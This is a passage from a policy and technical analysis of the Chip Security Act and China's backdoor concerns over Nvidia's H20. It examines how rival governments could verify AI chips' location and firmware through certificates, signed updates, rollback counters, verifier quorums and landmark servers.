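China's government had raised the possibility of hidden control over American chips well before the Chip Security Act neared passage. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that the company had designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material.

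The proposed American mandate was part of the background when China's cyberspace watchdog summoned Nvidia over concerns about the security of its H20 chips. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentioned calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty.

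After the denial, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called for "convincing security proofs", and another state media outlet alleged that Nvidia could shut chips down through a hardware backdoor (The Standard, *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*). By August 12, officials had sent notices discouraging a range of Chinese companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to people familiar with the notices (Bloomberg Government, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025).

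Nvidia set out its position more fully in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, saying that its chips neither have nor should have such features. It cited the Clipper chip as proof that a backdoor built for one government creates a weakness others can exploit. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia distinguished kill switches from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's location finder.

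Supporters of the Act responded that they opposed those features too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the comparison with Clipper fails because pings need no new hardware, cannot read what a chip is computing, and would leave companies in charge of the process. It also cites the bill's clause on kill switches.

The supporters are right that a ping is very different from escrow, but they overstate the bill when they say it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause only avoids requiring them. Nvidia's distinction has also become harder to maintain now that its fleet monitoring software, which it first presented as optional, is compulsory for neoclouds abroad. The software is still not a backdoor, but Nvidia's argument relied on customers having a choice, and those neoclouds no longer have one.

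Beijing also had reasons to exaggerate its fears, since discouraging purchases of the H20 would help Chinese chipmakers, so the dispute is poor evidence that the chip had a backdoor. It does suggest that an American mandate would meet distrust in China, because neither a company's denial nor a limit on what US law requires would give Chinese officials anything they could test.

### What Beijing could infer from an American-held key

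Even if Nvidia kept the certifying key safe and never misused it, Beijing couldn't confirm this from the signatures, because a certificate for a decoy would be mathematically as valid as one for a real chip. Beijing could therefore infer very little from years without a known forgery. A remote shutdown would at least be visible, but years without one would also offer limited reassurance, since a government might save a kill switch for a crisis.

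Beijing could reasonably infer that Washington might be able to gain use of the key by legal order, persuasion or theft. Clipper is an example of persuasion. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone encryption device with no escrow. Blaze recounts that the government persuaded the company to replace its encryption with Clipper and promised to buy a significant quantity of the new version. AT&T then recalled the original models. The change became public in 1993, but a foreign buyer could reasonably wonder whether a company might agree to a less public change.

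The inference matters most for chips in the United States, because Beijing would rely on their reports, and the American government would have a motive to hide violations and might have access to the certifying key. It matters less for chips in China, because Washington would be relying on those reports and has no reason to fear that its own side will forge them to hide Chinese violations.

An American agency could also try to frame China by forging reports from chips in Guizhou. China would have a better defense against this, because it could show inspectors the real chips. It would have no comparable way to expose decoys in Virginia without access to the site.

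Beijing could reasonably accept American-certified evidence when a lie would gain Washington little, as in a trial covering a few hundred chips. For a limit on large training runs, Beijing should want its own certificates for American chips and physical checks on a sample of those chips. Washington would be just as justified in refusing to rely on a Chinese company's certificates for chips in China.

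### What can be changed later

A certificate is a statement about a public key, so another authority can certify a chip's key without changing the chip, which is known as cross-signing. Under the Open Compute Project's draft, a device could hold certificates from several authorities, and a verifier could choose which to rely on. The draft is meant mainly for data center operators. An operator that has issued its own certificates can keep trusting its existing devices even if someone later steals the vendor's certifying key.

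The same mechanism could let a Chinese authority, alongside Nvidia, certify chips in Virginia. The authority would still need evidence that each key belonged to a real chip. It could rely on Nvidia's certificate on the day of registration, but a supervised inspection would be much stronger evidence.

A rival would also have to choose which key to certify. The attestation key on Nvidia's chips depends on the firmware, so a certificate for it would stop matching after a relevant firmware change. This could protect Beijing against an update it hadn't approved, but Beijing would have to certify the chips again after each such change it did approve. A certificate for the device key would remain valid after updates, and firmware approval would be a separate check.

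Current products don't fully support this arrangement. For its external roots of trust, which are separate from the GPU's own, NVIDIA (2026) does not support certificates from anyone else. The Open Compute Project's draft lists a contributor from Nvidia, but still has blank sections and leaves revocation out of its scope. A rival could work around missing support by keeping its own signed list of public keys outside the chips. Commerce could make this easier by requiring manufacturers to let owners export their chips' public keys and add other authorities' certificates. Export checks could continue to use Nvidia's.

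The fused key is permanent. If it leaks, Nvidia can revoke the chip's certificate, but the chip then loses its trusted identity unless it has another secret from which it can derive a new one. Blank fuses could provide that secret by letting the owner write a random value into them, but designers have to add the fuses before the chip is manufactured.

A flaw in how the chips protect their keys could expose a whole generation of chips. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data center GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

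## Deciding who may change the firmware

Makers can avoid replacing most flawed chips by correcting their firmware. But anyone who can correct a chip's firmware can also change what the chip reports and what it lets its owner do. Rivals would need a repair process that neither side could exploit.

### How a chip accepts or rejects firmware

Three protections control which firmware a modern AI chip will run:

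1. Secure boot. The startup checks begin with a small program in the boot ROM, memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This program runs the next piece of firmware only if the maker's signature on it is valid.
2. Signed updates. To change the firmware, the maker signs a new release with its secret key. Anybody can deliver the release, because the chip will reject it if someone alters it on the way.
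3. Rollback protection. Old releases still have valid signatures, even those with known flaws. Each release therefore has a version number, and the chip stores a floor, the lowest number it will accept.

The chip records the floor, the lowest version it will run, in fuses that it can burn but never restore, so the floor can only rise. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes how this works in Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design whose code the alliance maintains. A chip might run version 10 with a floor of 7, which lets its operator go back to version 9 if version 10 has a problem. Once the floor reaches 10, the operator can't go back and has to wait for a newer release.

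The fuses can also run out. Caliptra burns one each time the counter increases, so a 128-fuse counter allows 128 increases. At one increase a month, it would last more than ten years, but a 32-fuse counter would last less than three. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* describes a counter with 255 steps. A chip with a full counter still rejects the oldest releases but can't block newer ones that turn out to have flaws. CHIPS Alliance expects this to be rare, since makers can issue releases without raising the minimum version.

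The table shows which parts of a design like Caliptra the maker settles at the factory.

| Part | What the maker fixes at manufacture | What can change later |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | All of its code, including the signature methods it can check | Nothing |
| Signing keys | A fingerprint of the maker's list of public keys | The maker can retire some keys on the list |
| Version counter | The number of fuses | The floor can rise |
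| Rollback switch | A fuse that turns off rollback protection if someone burns it | Burning it is permanent |
| Firmware | Only the release installed at the factory | Any release that passes the signature and version checks can replace it |

Space for retiring keys is also limited. CHIPS Alliance lists only four bits for revoking the maker's elliptic-curve keys, one of the key types Caliptra supports.

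Nvidia's H100 appears to have all three protections. A product brief quoted in Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a security device that checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start, with rollback protection and key revocation.

### What an update can add

Firmware updates could add a location check or a shutdown function to chips already in use. Petrie describes firmware that would let a chip keep computing only with licenses from a regulator, each good for a set number of clock cycles. In his example, a license covers 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. He estimated that engineers could build a trial version in about three months and a sturdier one in six, then send it to chips already sold.

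Petrie proposed a kill switch to enforce export controls, and nothing suggests that Nvidia has built one. But a Chinese laboratory could examine an H100 today, correctly find no kill switch, and still be unable to rule one out next year. The Chip Security Act would not prevent Nvidia from adding one.

A maker could also sign firmware that reports false information. A verifier with its own list of approved firmware fingerprints would notice the change, but one that relied on Nvidia's list might not. Nvidia generates the fingerprints on its list when it builds the firmware, and its own service determines whether a chip passes. If Nvidia changed the firmware and the list together, the chip would still pass.

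A rival should therefore keep its own list of approved firmware and reject anything unfamiliar until its specialists have reviewed it. It should also ask what the chip was running between inspections, because an operator might start approved firmware for an inspection and replace it afterward. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that would advance whenever the chip ran without properly signed firmware. Inspectors could read the counter on their next visit, but designers would have to build it into the silicon.

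### Limiting whoever signs

The simplest remedy is to make all the firmware immutable, so that inspectors would need to review the code only once and no later signed update could change it. But this is too risky, because nobody could repair flaws found later. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies.

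Designers could instead freeze only a small core that measures the rest of the firmware. The rest could be updated as quickly as before, and the core would report a new fingerprint for each update. Where the attestation key depends on the firmware, as it does on Nvidia's chips, repaired firmware gets a new key that the flawed firmware never had. A verifier can then stop accepting the old key. The core couldn't prevent the maker from signing harmful firmware, but it would reveal that the firmware had changed.

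A flaw in the core would be permanent, so the core needs a thorough review before manufacture. NCC Group (2023), a security company, had two consultants spend 30 person-days on Caliptra's boot ROM and firmware. The developers fixed the flaws the consultants reported, then fixed another that was found on retesting. This happened about five months before the first version of the Caliptra specification came out. If chips had already shipped, a flaw found in the ROM could have been permanent.

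Requiring several signers would stop a bad release before it ran. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that ignores unknown and duplicate signers, counts the valid signatures and accepts the release once there are enough. The required number could depend on the update. A change to one setting within an agreed range might need a simple majority, while replacing the whole system might need nearly every signer.

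Joint approval makes every repair wait for the slowest necessary signer. It also gives some signers a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a government that had secretly found a flaw could exploit it while refusing to sign the fix. If a few signers can extend the life of old firmware, they could approve a stricter release in public and secretly extend the old one for their own data centers.

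A public log of firmware releases would make secret releases harder. Each entry would contain the fingerprints of a release and of the previous entry, so anyone who had saved the latest entry could tell if someone later altered an earlier one. Chips would need to reject any release without a signed receipt from the log, or a maker could leave a secret release out of it. The two governments would also need to compare their copies of the log, in case its operator had given them different versions.

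Logging adds almost no delay, but publishing a repair helps attackers, who can compare it with the old firmware to find the flaw. A log also can't prove that a release is harmless, or that the signer never approved another one. Petrie and Aarne think that ruling out another approved release would probably require hardware evidence from every device holding the signer's secret key. If those devices numbered everything they signed, a missing number would prompt questions.

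A delay before activation would give the other side time to study each release. Chips might wait 30 days after a release entered the log, timed by a clock that the owner couldn't reset. A delay suits new functions but is dangerous for urgent repairs, because attackers could study the fix while every chip was still vulnerable. An emergency exception should need more signatures than an ordinary release, so that the maker couldn't avoid the delay by calling ordinary releases emergencies.

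Owners could also have the right to refuse updates. According to the Open Compute Project, Caliptra provides for this with two signatures, the maker's, which confirms that the firmware is genuine, and the owner's, which authorizes its installation. A Chinese operator could use this right to block an update that adds a shutdown function, but also to block one that fixes a flaw that lets it cheat.

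Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough if the chip only has to produce evidence, because a verifier can see which version the chip is running. After a deadline, the verifier could stop accepting reports from the old version, though the owner could keep using the chip. Voluntary updates would not be enough if the chip had to enforce new rules. In that case, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests blocking chips that miss a regular update. Withholding updates could then shut chips down just as withholding licenses could, which is a strong reason to begin with reporting alone.

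Mutual verification works best with a small core of firmware that no one can change, joint signatures on the code above it, and a log that the chips check. Owners should be able to refuse updates, though their chips would then fail verification. Only updates that add new functions should have to wait. For export enforcement, the maker can be the only signer, because the US government can already put legal pressure on an American company.

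### When the attestation code has a flaw

Suppose an agreement covers 10,000 American-designed chips in Virginia and 10,000 in Guizhou. On day 0, an engineer at the chipmaker discovers that an owner can make the attestation code sign a false figure for how much computation a chip has done.

Assume the company needs 10 days to write and test a repair, and operators need 14 days to install it. Each government needs 21 days to review the code, about as long as two people need for 30 person-days of work. The governments review it at the same time. Under joint signing, operators start installing the repair when both governments have approved it.

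| Design | Who can repair the chips | When repairs finish | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single signer | The company | Day 24 | That the firmware has changed, but not what the change does unless the company shares the code |
| Joint signers | The company, with both governments' approval | Day 45 | The code, before any chip runs it |
| Fully frozen | Nobody | Never | That the flawed code is still there |

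The single-signer design repairs the chips soonest, but Beijing may not learn of the flaw until the release appears on day 10. If the company had told Washington on day 0, American operators could have used those ten days to falsify their figures. After the release, Beijing would have to accept firmware it hadn't reviewed or reject reports from every repaired chip. If Beijing took 21 days to review the code, it could trust the new reports from day 31. It would therefore lose two weeks of usable evidence under joint signing, compared with three under the single-signer design.

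Under joint signing, the company would have to explain the flaw to both governments, and either could exploit it during the review. The agreement should therefore stop counting the affected reports on day 0 and bring in inspectors or outside sensors until the repair is in place. This would also make a veto less useful, because a government that blocked the repair could no longer benefit from false reports. A deadline for signing or raising a technical objection would discourage delay for its own sake.

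With fully frozen firmware, the parties could only stop using the faulty figure, rely on other evidence or replace the chips. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume, replacing all 20,000 would cost $600 million, and a corrected design might take years to arrive. If only a small core were frozen and the flaw lay above it, the parties could repair the chips on the joint-signer timetable. If the flaw were in the core, they would have the same three options as with fully frozen firmware. Apple has had unpatchable flaws of this kind in its boot ROM.

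Installing the repair doesn't stop a chip from running the old release, which still has a valid signature. Petrie warns that chips can keep using a flawed release indefinitely unless someone raises the minimum allowed version above it. An owner could run the repaired version during a check, then restart with the old one, so the verifier needs to see the minimum version as well as the current one. Raising the minimum immediately would leave operators unable to return to the old version if the repair made their machines crash, so the parties might wait two weeks and inspect more often in the meantime.

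The repair also can't restore confidence in earlier reports. If the flawed version had run for a year, that year's figures would be in doubt. Records of which version each chip ran, and when, would at least show the parties which figures to recheck by other means.

### Provisions for the first mandate

Some protections need space in the silicon or code in the boot ROM, so officials should add them to the list of features they request by the end of 2027:

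- empty slots for the fingerprints of additional signers' keys, with spares in case a signer loses its key;
- a boot ROM that can check several signatures, with fuses that can raise the required number later;
- a frozen core that measures the firmware and signs its version number, the floor and the list of current signers;
- enough fuses to raise the floor and retire keys throughout the chip's life;
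- a rollback switch that nobody can use on chips sold to customers, with its setting included in the attestation.

Three slots would take up only 1,152 bits, since a key fingerprint in Caliptra is 384 bits long. They would not interfere with export enforcement, because the maker could remain the only signer until an agreement required others.

The rule for who may fill a key slot matters as much as having the slot. If the maker could fill the slot alone, it could add a second key of its own and appear to have a partner. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, written for another open root of trust, offers a partial model in which either the chip's creator or its previous owner endorses the next owner's key. For mutual verification, both the maker and the current owner should have to approve a new signer.

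The parties can choose the signers and fill the slots later. They can also add the log, the review deadlines and the emergency procedure through agreements and updates, though a reliable delay still depends on a secure clock in the chip.

Chips without these slots could get a weaker form of joint approval. The maker could issue firmware that required other parties to sign later updates to the layers above it. The boot ROM would still accept replacement firmware signed by the maker alone, so the maker could undo the arrangement. But if the ROM measured the replacement, a rival would see the change. Baker and colleagues suggest transferring approval to a chosen verifier by revoking keys, but the chip would need to hold another key that its boot ROM could accept.

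Commerce could improve the first rule without waiting for new chips. It could require every location report to include the firmware version and, where the chip can supply it, the version floor. It could also require makers to publish the fingerprint of each release that affects the check, keep a copy of that release for later examination, and get the owner's consent before adding any function that could disable the chip.

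## Choosing who runs the verifier servers

Publishing the fingerprint of each firmware release helps only if somebody compares it with the chips' reports. Whoever does this decides which chips pass, and Nvidia usually does it for its own chips. That is convenient for an export rule, but a rival government would want to do the comparison itself or share it on terms that neither side controlled.

### The roles in a check

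The IETF architecture for remote attestation divides the work into roles, and one organization can fill several of them. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and China's Huawei helped write it, so companies in the US and China already share its vocabulary.

| Role | What it involves | Who fills it for Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Producing signed evidence | The chip |
| Endorser | Vouching that the chip can produce honest evidence | Nvidia, through its certificates |
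| Reference value provider | Supplying the approved measurements | Nvidia |
| Verifier owner | Setting the rules for what passes | Nvidia, for its cloud service |
| Verifier | Comparing the evidence with those measurements | Nvidia's cloud service, or software the customer runs |
| Relying party | Acting on the verdict | The operator, or a government |

The evidence can reach a verifier in two ways. In the "passport" model, the operator sends it to a verifier, receives a signed verdict and shows it to anyone who asks. In the "background-check" model, the operator gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier of its choice.

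Rival governments should prefer background checks to passports. *Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture* (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2024) points out that if several verifiers can issue passports, a dishonest operator can collect all their verdicts and show only the favorable ones. A passport also contains only the verdict, so a government that receives one can confirm who signed it but can't repeat the comparison.

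### Nvidia's path from chip to verdict

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software now compulsory for neoclouds abroad, works roughly as follows:

1. The operator enrolls the host agent with a central server, or backend. The backend tells the agent where to send data and where to obtain a nonce, the random number that shows a reply is new.
2. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects measurements that the chip has signed.
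3. The signed measurements go to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which runs in the cloud.
4. NRAS compares them with a reference manifest, a signed list of expected values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware.
5. NRAS returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the operator sees the result on a dashboard.

A pass doesn't establish where a server is. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", which can be data centers, states or countries, but NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* shows that the operator assigns machines to them by hand. Without a separate check, a server's listing under Malaysia is only its operator's claim.

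A foreign government that relied on NRAS would have to trust Nvidia to certify only real chips, approve only trustworthy firmware, report revoked certificates promptly and make the comparison truthfully. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service, NRAS runs in an attested enclave, a protected environment that can produce evidence of its own software. The IETF architecture allows a relying party to check such evidence before accepting a verifier's results. But that would reassure Beijing only if its specialists could examine the NRAS code and trusted the processor running it.

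### What a second government can check for itself

Nvidia's customers can use a local verifier or an on-premises product called Trust Outpost instead of NRAS. Nvidia's *Integration Options* rates NRAS highest of the three for security and lowest for local control.

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that the local verifier still gets manifests and certificate statuses from Nvidia's servers. Trust Outpost stores copies of both, so it can work in a data center with no outside connection. But NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says that a customer needs an agreement with Nvidia to get Trust Outpost.

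A verdict from another company may still depend on the chipmaker. Intel runs a verifier, Trust Authority, which checks evidence from Intel processors. When a customer also wants an Nvidia GPU checked, Intel normally forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's verifier, NRAS, and issues no verdict if NRAS is unavailable. Intel can use a local verifier instead, but it still depends on Nvidia for manifests and certificate status.

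A Chinese ministry that ran its own verifier would depend on Nvidia for the same things, and an outage, a commercial dispute or a new American sanction could interrupt the supply.

The ministry could replace the manifests with a list of firmware that its own specialists had reviewed. Certificate status is harder to replace because it can change at any time, for instance after a key leaks. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a server that returns the status of individual certificates in real time. If Nvidia also published a signed list of revoked certificates each day, any verifier could work from a copy at most a day old. Nvidia would then not learn which chips the ministry was checking.

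### One verifier or several

Commerce could run a national server or rely on a vendor's. A later agreement could add parallel verifiers, each of which receives the same evidence and reaches its own verdict. It could also set up a quorum, in which a chip passes if enough verifiers approve it.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What speaks for it | Main weakness between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| National server | One government | Officials are legally responsible for the verdict | The other side must accept verdicts from its rival |
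| Vendor server | The chip's maker | It already exists, and the maker knows its firmware | The maker judges its own products and is subject to one government's laws |
| Parallel verifiers | Each government, for itself | Neither side has to trust the other's server | The two sides may reach opposite verdicts |
| Quorum | A set number of verifiers | It gives one verdict that neither side controls | A neutral member may hold the deciding vote |

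Engineers at the IETF are working on systems with several verifiers, mainly for other purposes. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a lead verifier that splits a server's evidence by component and sends each part to a specialist, such as the maker of the processor or GPU. In another pattern, the verifiers pass the evidence along a chain. These patterns suit machines with parts from many suppliers, but they wouldn't settle a dispute between rivals, because only one verifier checks each component. The lead verifier and the specialists also have to trust one another fully.

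Zhang and colleagues' earlier draft, which expired in 2025, is closer to what rivals would need. The relying party sends the chip one nonce, receives one set of evidence and forwards it to every verifier, so the chip doesn't have to produce new evidence for each one. The relying party then combines the verdicts, perhaps by majority vote.

However, the choice of nonce would be a weak point under an agreement. If the US government chose it alone, an American agency could tell a data center in Virginia the number a day early. The chips there could sign their evidence while running approved firmware, then switch to other firmware before the official check. The nonce should therefore combine random numbers from both governments, so that neither could know it before the other released its part.

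### Working the quorum

Suppose an agreement sets up five verifiers, with two run by the United States, two by China and one by a neutral country such as Switzerland. Each verifier has one vote, and a chip needs three votes to pass.

Approving a chip takes three of the five votes, so the two American verifiers can't approve or block one alone. The same is true of the two Chinese verifiers. If American officials tried to pass a decoy in Virginia, they would need the Swiss vote. If they tried to reject a genuine chip in Guizhou, the Chinese and Swiss verifiers could still pass it.

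A third American seat would upset this balance, and changing the number of votes needed wouldn't restore it.

| US, Chinese and neutral seats | Votes needed to pass | Can the US pass a chip alone? | Can the US block a chip alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 of 5 | No | No |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 of 6 | Yes | No |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4 of 6 | No | Yes |
| 3, 2, 0 | 3 of 5 | Yes | Yes |

China could neither pass nor block a chip alone under any of these arrangements. In general, if one side has *m* of the *n* seats and a chip needs *k* votes, that side can do neither alone only when

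*m* < *k* ≤ *n* − *m*

If a side held three of the six seats, *k* would have to be both more than 3 and no more than 3, which is impossible. Each side must therefore have fewer than half the seats.

Determining which side influences each seat may be harder than agreeing on the number of seats. A Swiss verifier that rented its servers from an American cloud company, or copied its list of approved firmware from Nvidia, could in effect give the United States a third seat. Beijing would have similar influence over a neutral country that depended on Chinese equipment. The agreement would need rules on who supplies each verifier's hardware, software and reference values.

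Even a well-designed quorum gives the neutral country the deciding vote whenever the two sides split. Beijing might not accept a Swiss decision that 1,000 disputed chips in Virginia were genuine, but it wouldn't have to rely on that decision if its own verifier also received the evidence and reached a verdict. Parallel verifiers like this are simpler than a quorum, which the parties need only for decisions they must make together, such as whether a chip counts toward a declared total or whether to send a joint inspection team.

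### Disagreements and outages

Verifiers can disagree without anyone cheating. Zhang and colleagues note that verifiers may have different reference values or apply different rules, though an attacker may also have compromised one of them. The most common cause under an agreement would probably be a firmware update that one government had approved and the other was still reviewing.

The parties could sort out most disagreements more easily if verifiers reported the result of each step as well as an overall pass or fail. Nvidia's format already does this, with separate entries for the signature, the nonce, the certificates and the firmware. The parties could then work through a dispute in order:

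1. **Recalculate the signature.** A signature is either valid or not. If two verifiers disagree about one, anyone with the evidence and the public key can find out which is wrong.
2. **Compare the firmware lists.** If one side simply hasn't finished its review, the chip's status can stay open until the review deadline.
3. **Challenge the chip again.** A new nonce would show whether the original evidence was damaged or out of date.
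4. **Send inspectors.** They can examine the machine if the first three steps don't explain the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a "verifier manager" could lower the reputation of verifiers that are often in the minority and recommend them less. This might help a company find faulty servers, but it would be dangerous between rivals. If the American and Swiss verifiers repeatedly approved decoys, the manager would lower the reputation of the Chinese verifiers for correctly rejecting them.

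Using several verifiers can also keep a system running when some fail. If one server is unavailable 1 percent of the time, checks that depend on it stop for 3.65 days a year. With five such servers and three votes needed, checks stop only when at least three servers are down together. If their failures are unrelated, that adds up to about five minutes a year. But if all five could not respond without Nvidia's certificate server, checks would stop whenever that server was down. Daily copies of the revocation list would avoid this.

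If the Swiss server fails, the two American or the two Chinese verifiers can also block a chip alone, because three of the remaining four must approve it. A government that wanted this power would have a reason to attack the Swiss server. Switzerland could keep backup servers that share its one vote, and a chip could keep its last verdict for a fixed period, perhaps 48 hours, while too few verifiers are available.

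### Where the landmark servers go

Location checks need a second set of servers, called landmarks, to time a chip's replies. Avellar reports that developers have built a rudimentary version of this system for the H100, and proposes placing trusted landmarks in or near major data center hubs. The later of the two IAPS documents adds that landmarks should be densest near the borders of restricted countries, and that sites connected directly to local internet providers are preferable because a cloud company's private network can add delay.

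Rented cloud servers are cheap and probably good enough to catch smugglers. But a landmark server that the United States rented in Guizhou would be under Chinese jurisdiction, and Chinese officials might be able to copy its keys or falsify its clock, so the United States would want a server it physically controlled.

A consulate would offer a verifier server some protection, but it might be too far from the chips. Guangzhou, for example, is about 780 km from Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou. A server in a Guangzhou consulate could at best show that a chip in Guiyang was within 780 km, and many other data centers would also be within that distance. Each government would therefore need sealed servers at or near the other's sites, along with the right to inspect them.

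Pooling everyone's measurements works only when few landmarks are dishonest. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) presents a location system designed to tolerate false readings. It could withstand up to 2 percent dishonest landmarks, with a 12 percent error rate in identifying machines that falsely claimed to be in the United States. That limit allows two dishonest landmarks in a network of 100, but under an agreement each government might run 50 of them.

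Each government should calculate locations from its own landmarks and use the other's readings as a cross-check. Suppose an American landmark in Singapore places a chip within 400 km of itself, while a Chinese landmark in Guiyang places it within 300 km. The two cities are about 2,800 km apart, so one chip can't be in both areas. Either someone has reported a false time, or two devices are using the same key.

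Landmarks can also check one another. *VerLoc* (2021) describes a system in which servers announce their locations, measure the signal delays between them in pairs and publish the results, so no central authority has to confirm the locations. The United States and China could each use this method to test whether the other's landmarks are where it declared them to be. As with chips, added delay or a copied key could make the results wrong.

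The shared nonce proposed for software checks would not be safe for timing. If an operator knew the nonce before a landmark sent it, the chip could sign it early and reply too soon, which would make the chip look closer than it was. Each landmark must therefore choose its own nonce and keep it secret until it starts its clock.

### When a chip does not answer

A chip may fail to answer a verifier server's challenge because it is switched off, a cable has failed or its operator has blocked the server. Under an export rule, BIS can ask the owner what happened. Under an agreement between governments, the operator may be acting on its own government's orders, and if the chip never answers, the server gets no information about where it is.

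Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a principle from nuclear non-proliferation, under which inspectors can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation. An agreement could also make refusal itself a violation, so the other side would not have to prove what the chips that weren't reporting were doing.

The parties would first need to determine whether a missing reply was deliberate or caused by a fault. If a chip in Virginia replied to American and Swiss servers but never to Chinese ones, the chip itself would be working. The Swiss verifier could then forward a nonce (a one-time random number) from a Chinese server to the chip and return the signed reply. This would show which firmware the chip was running, but the detour would make the response time useless for confirming the chip's location.

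If a chip didn't respond, an agreement might allow 24 hours for repeated attempts over different networks, then give the host government three days to explain or repair the problem. If the chip still didn't respond, inspectors could visit. Operators could give notice of planned maintenance, within a yearly limit.

The right to send challenges would need limits too. A government could overload a data center's connection with them, or use frequent challenges to learn when the other side moved or shut down its chips. One scheduled challenge a day for each chip, plus a few surprise challenges, would probably be enough.

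### Starting with one server

For export enforcement, Commerce has good reasons to start with a single verifier for each manufacturer's chips. One operator can correct a mistaken verdict or approve an urgent firmware repair within hours, while a quorum would have to wait for a third vote. Having one operator would also make it clear where an exporter can appeal and whom a court can order to produce records.

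Using one verifier server instead of five also gives attackers fewer places to steal device data. The IETF document warns that evidence reveals a great deal about a device, and that attackers can target it more effectively if they know it is running weak firmware.

A vendor's server would be the quickest to set up, but the vendor would have a conflict of interest because a failed check might stop its sales. Commerce could limit this conflict by requiring the vendor to keep the signed evidence behind each verdict. BIS or a contractor could then repeat a random sample of the comparisons. A rival could later use the same records, although it would have to trust that the vendor had kept all of them.

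Commerce could keep other arrangements possible with a few inexpensive requirements:

- **A documented evidence format.** Nvidia publishes the fields in its verdicts. The rule should also require documentation for the signed evidence itself, so that other people can write software to check it.
- **Published reference values.** Nvidia already offers them for some networking equipment in a draft IETF format, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. It could do the same for its AI chips.
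- **More than one verifier.** As with landmark servers, owners should be able to authorize additional verifiers, and the host agent should be able to send evidence to all of them.

Meeting the last requirement would mean changing Nvidia's agent. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, an operator can choose the backend's address but must unenroll the agent before switching to another. The code is public, so adding a second address should be a modest job. It would be much harder to fix firmware that accepted challenges only from a server whose key the manufacturer had built into the chip.

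The IETF document says designers must also choose how to prove that evidence is new "very early in the design", because the choice affects how many messages a check needs and whether different systems can work together. Nonces suit rivals better than broadcasting a shared marker for each time period. Someone who tampered with the broadcasts could keep every verifier in an old period, so that outdated evidence still looked current.

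Commerce could test these provisions without involving China. An allied government such as Japan's could run a second verifier for a few thousand chips, using the same evidence as the vendor but its own software and firmware list. The trial would show how often two honest verifiers disagree, and how much of the work still depends on the vendor's servers.

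## Limiting what the evidence reveals

Every verifier that receives evidence from a chip also learns something about the chip's owner. This would matter little in a trial with Japan, but under an agreement with China, a report detailed enough to catch a smuggler could also show Chinese intelligence where American data centers are and what they are used for.

### What Nvidia's software collects

A location and integrity check needs only a signed reply, the time it took, evidence that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, and measurements of the firmware. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, because Nvidia designed it mainly to help operators keep their machines running well. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the host agent gathers and why.

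| Information | What the agent collects | Does a location and integrity check need it? | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial numbers of GPUs and disks, and other unique identifiers | For export checks, the GPU's identity; otherwise only evidence that it is genuine | Which sale a chip came from |
| Network | Host name, public and private internet addresses | An address that the landmark server can reach | Which machines share a site |
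| Software | Versions of the firmware, driver and operating system | The firmware version, and sometimes the driver | Which machines have known weaknesses |
| Use | How busy each part of the chip is, memory in use, traffic between chips | No | When a large job starts and how many chips it uses |
| Power | Current power, total energy, temperature | No | How hard a site is working |

The agent's list doesn't include the owner or the site, but Nvidia can usually identify both because operators enroll machines through an Nvidia account and can sort them into named zones. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, operators can also download the whole inventory as a spreadsheet, and the service keeps data for 365 days unless they change the setting. An intruder could therefore obtain a year of data.

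Nvidia collects one usage reading to help engineers tune models that are already serving users, and another to help them analyze training. A third measures how heavily a job uses the links between chips. Together, these readings would probably let an analyst distinguish a large training run from the ordinary work of serving users.

When NVIDIA made the software compulsory for neoclouds abroad, it said the tool would let customers verify the "identity and location" of their products for BIS audits. Verifying these doesn't require the usage or power readings. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the agent can already write its data to local files instead of sending them to a server. Commerce could therefore require a short location and integrity report and leave the rest to NVIDIA's contracts with its customers. Operators could keep the usage readings locally in case they were needed to measure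 computation under a later agreement.

### What a rival could do with the data

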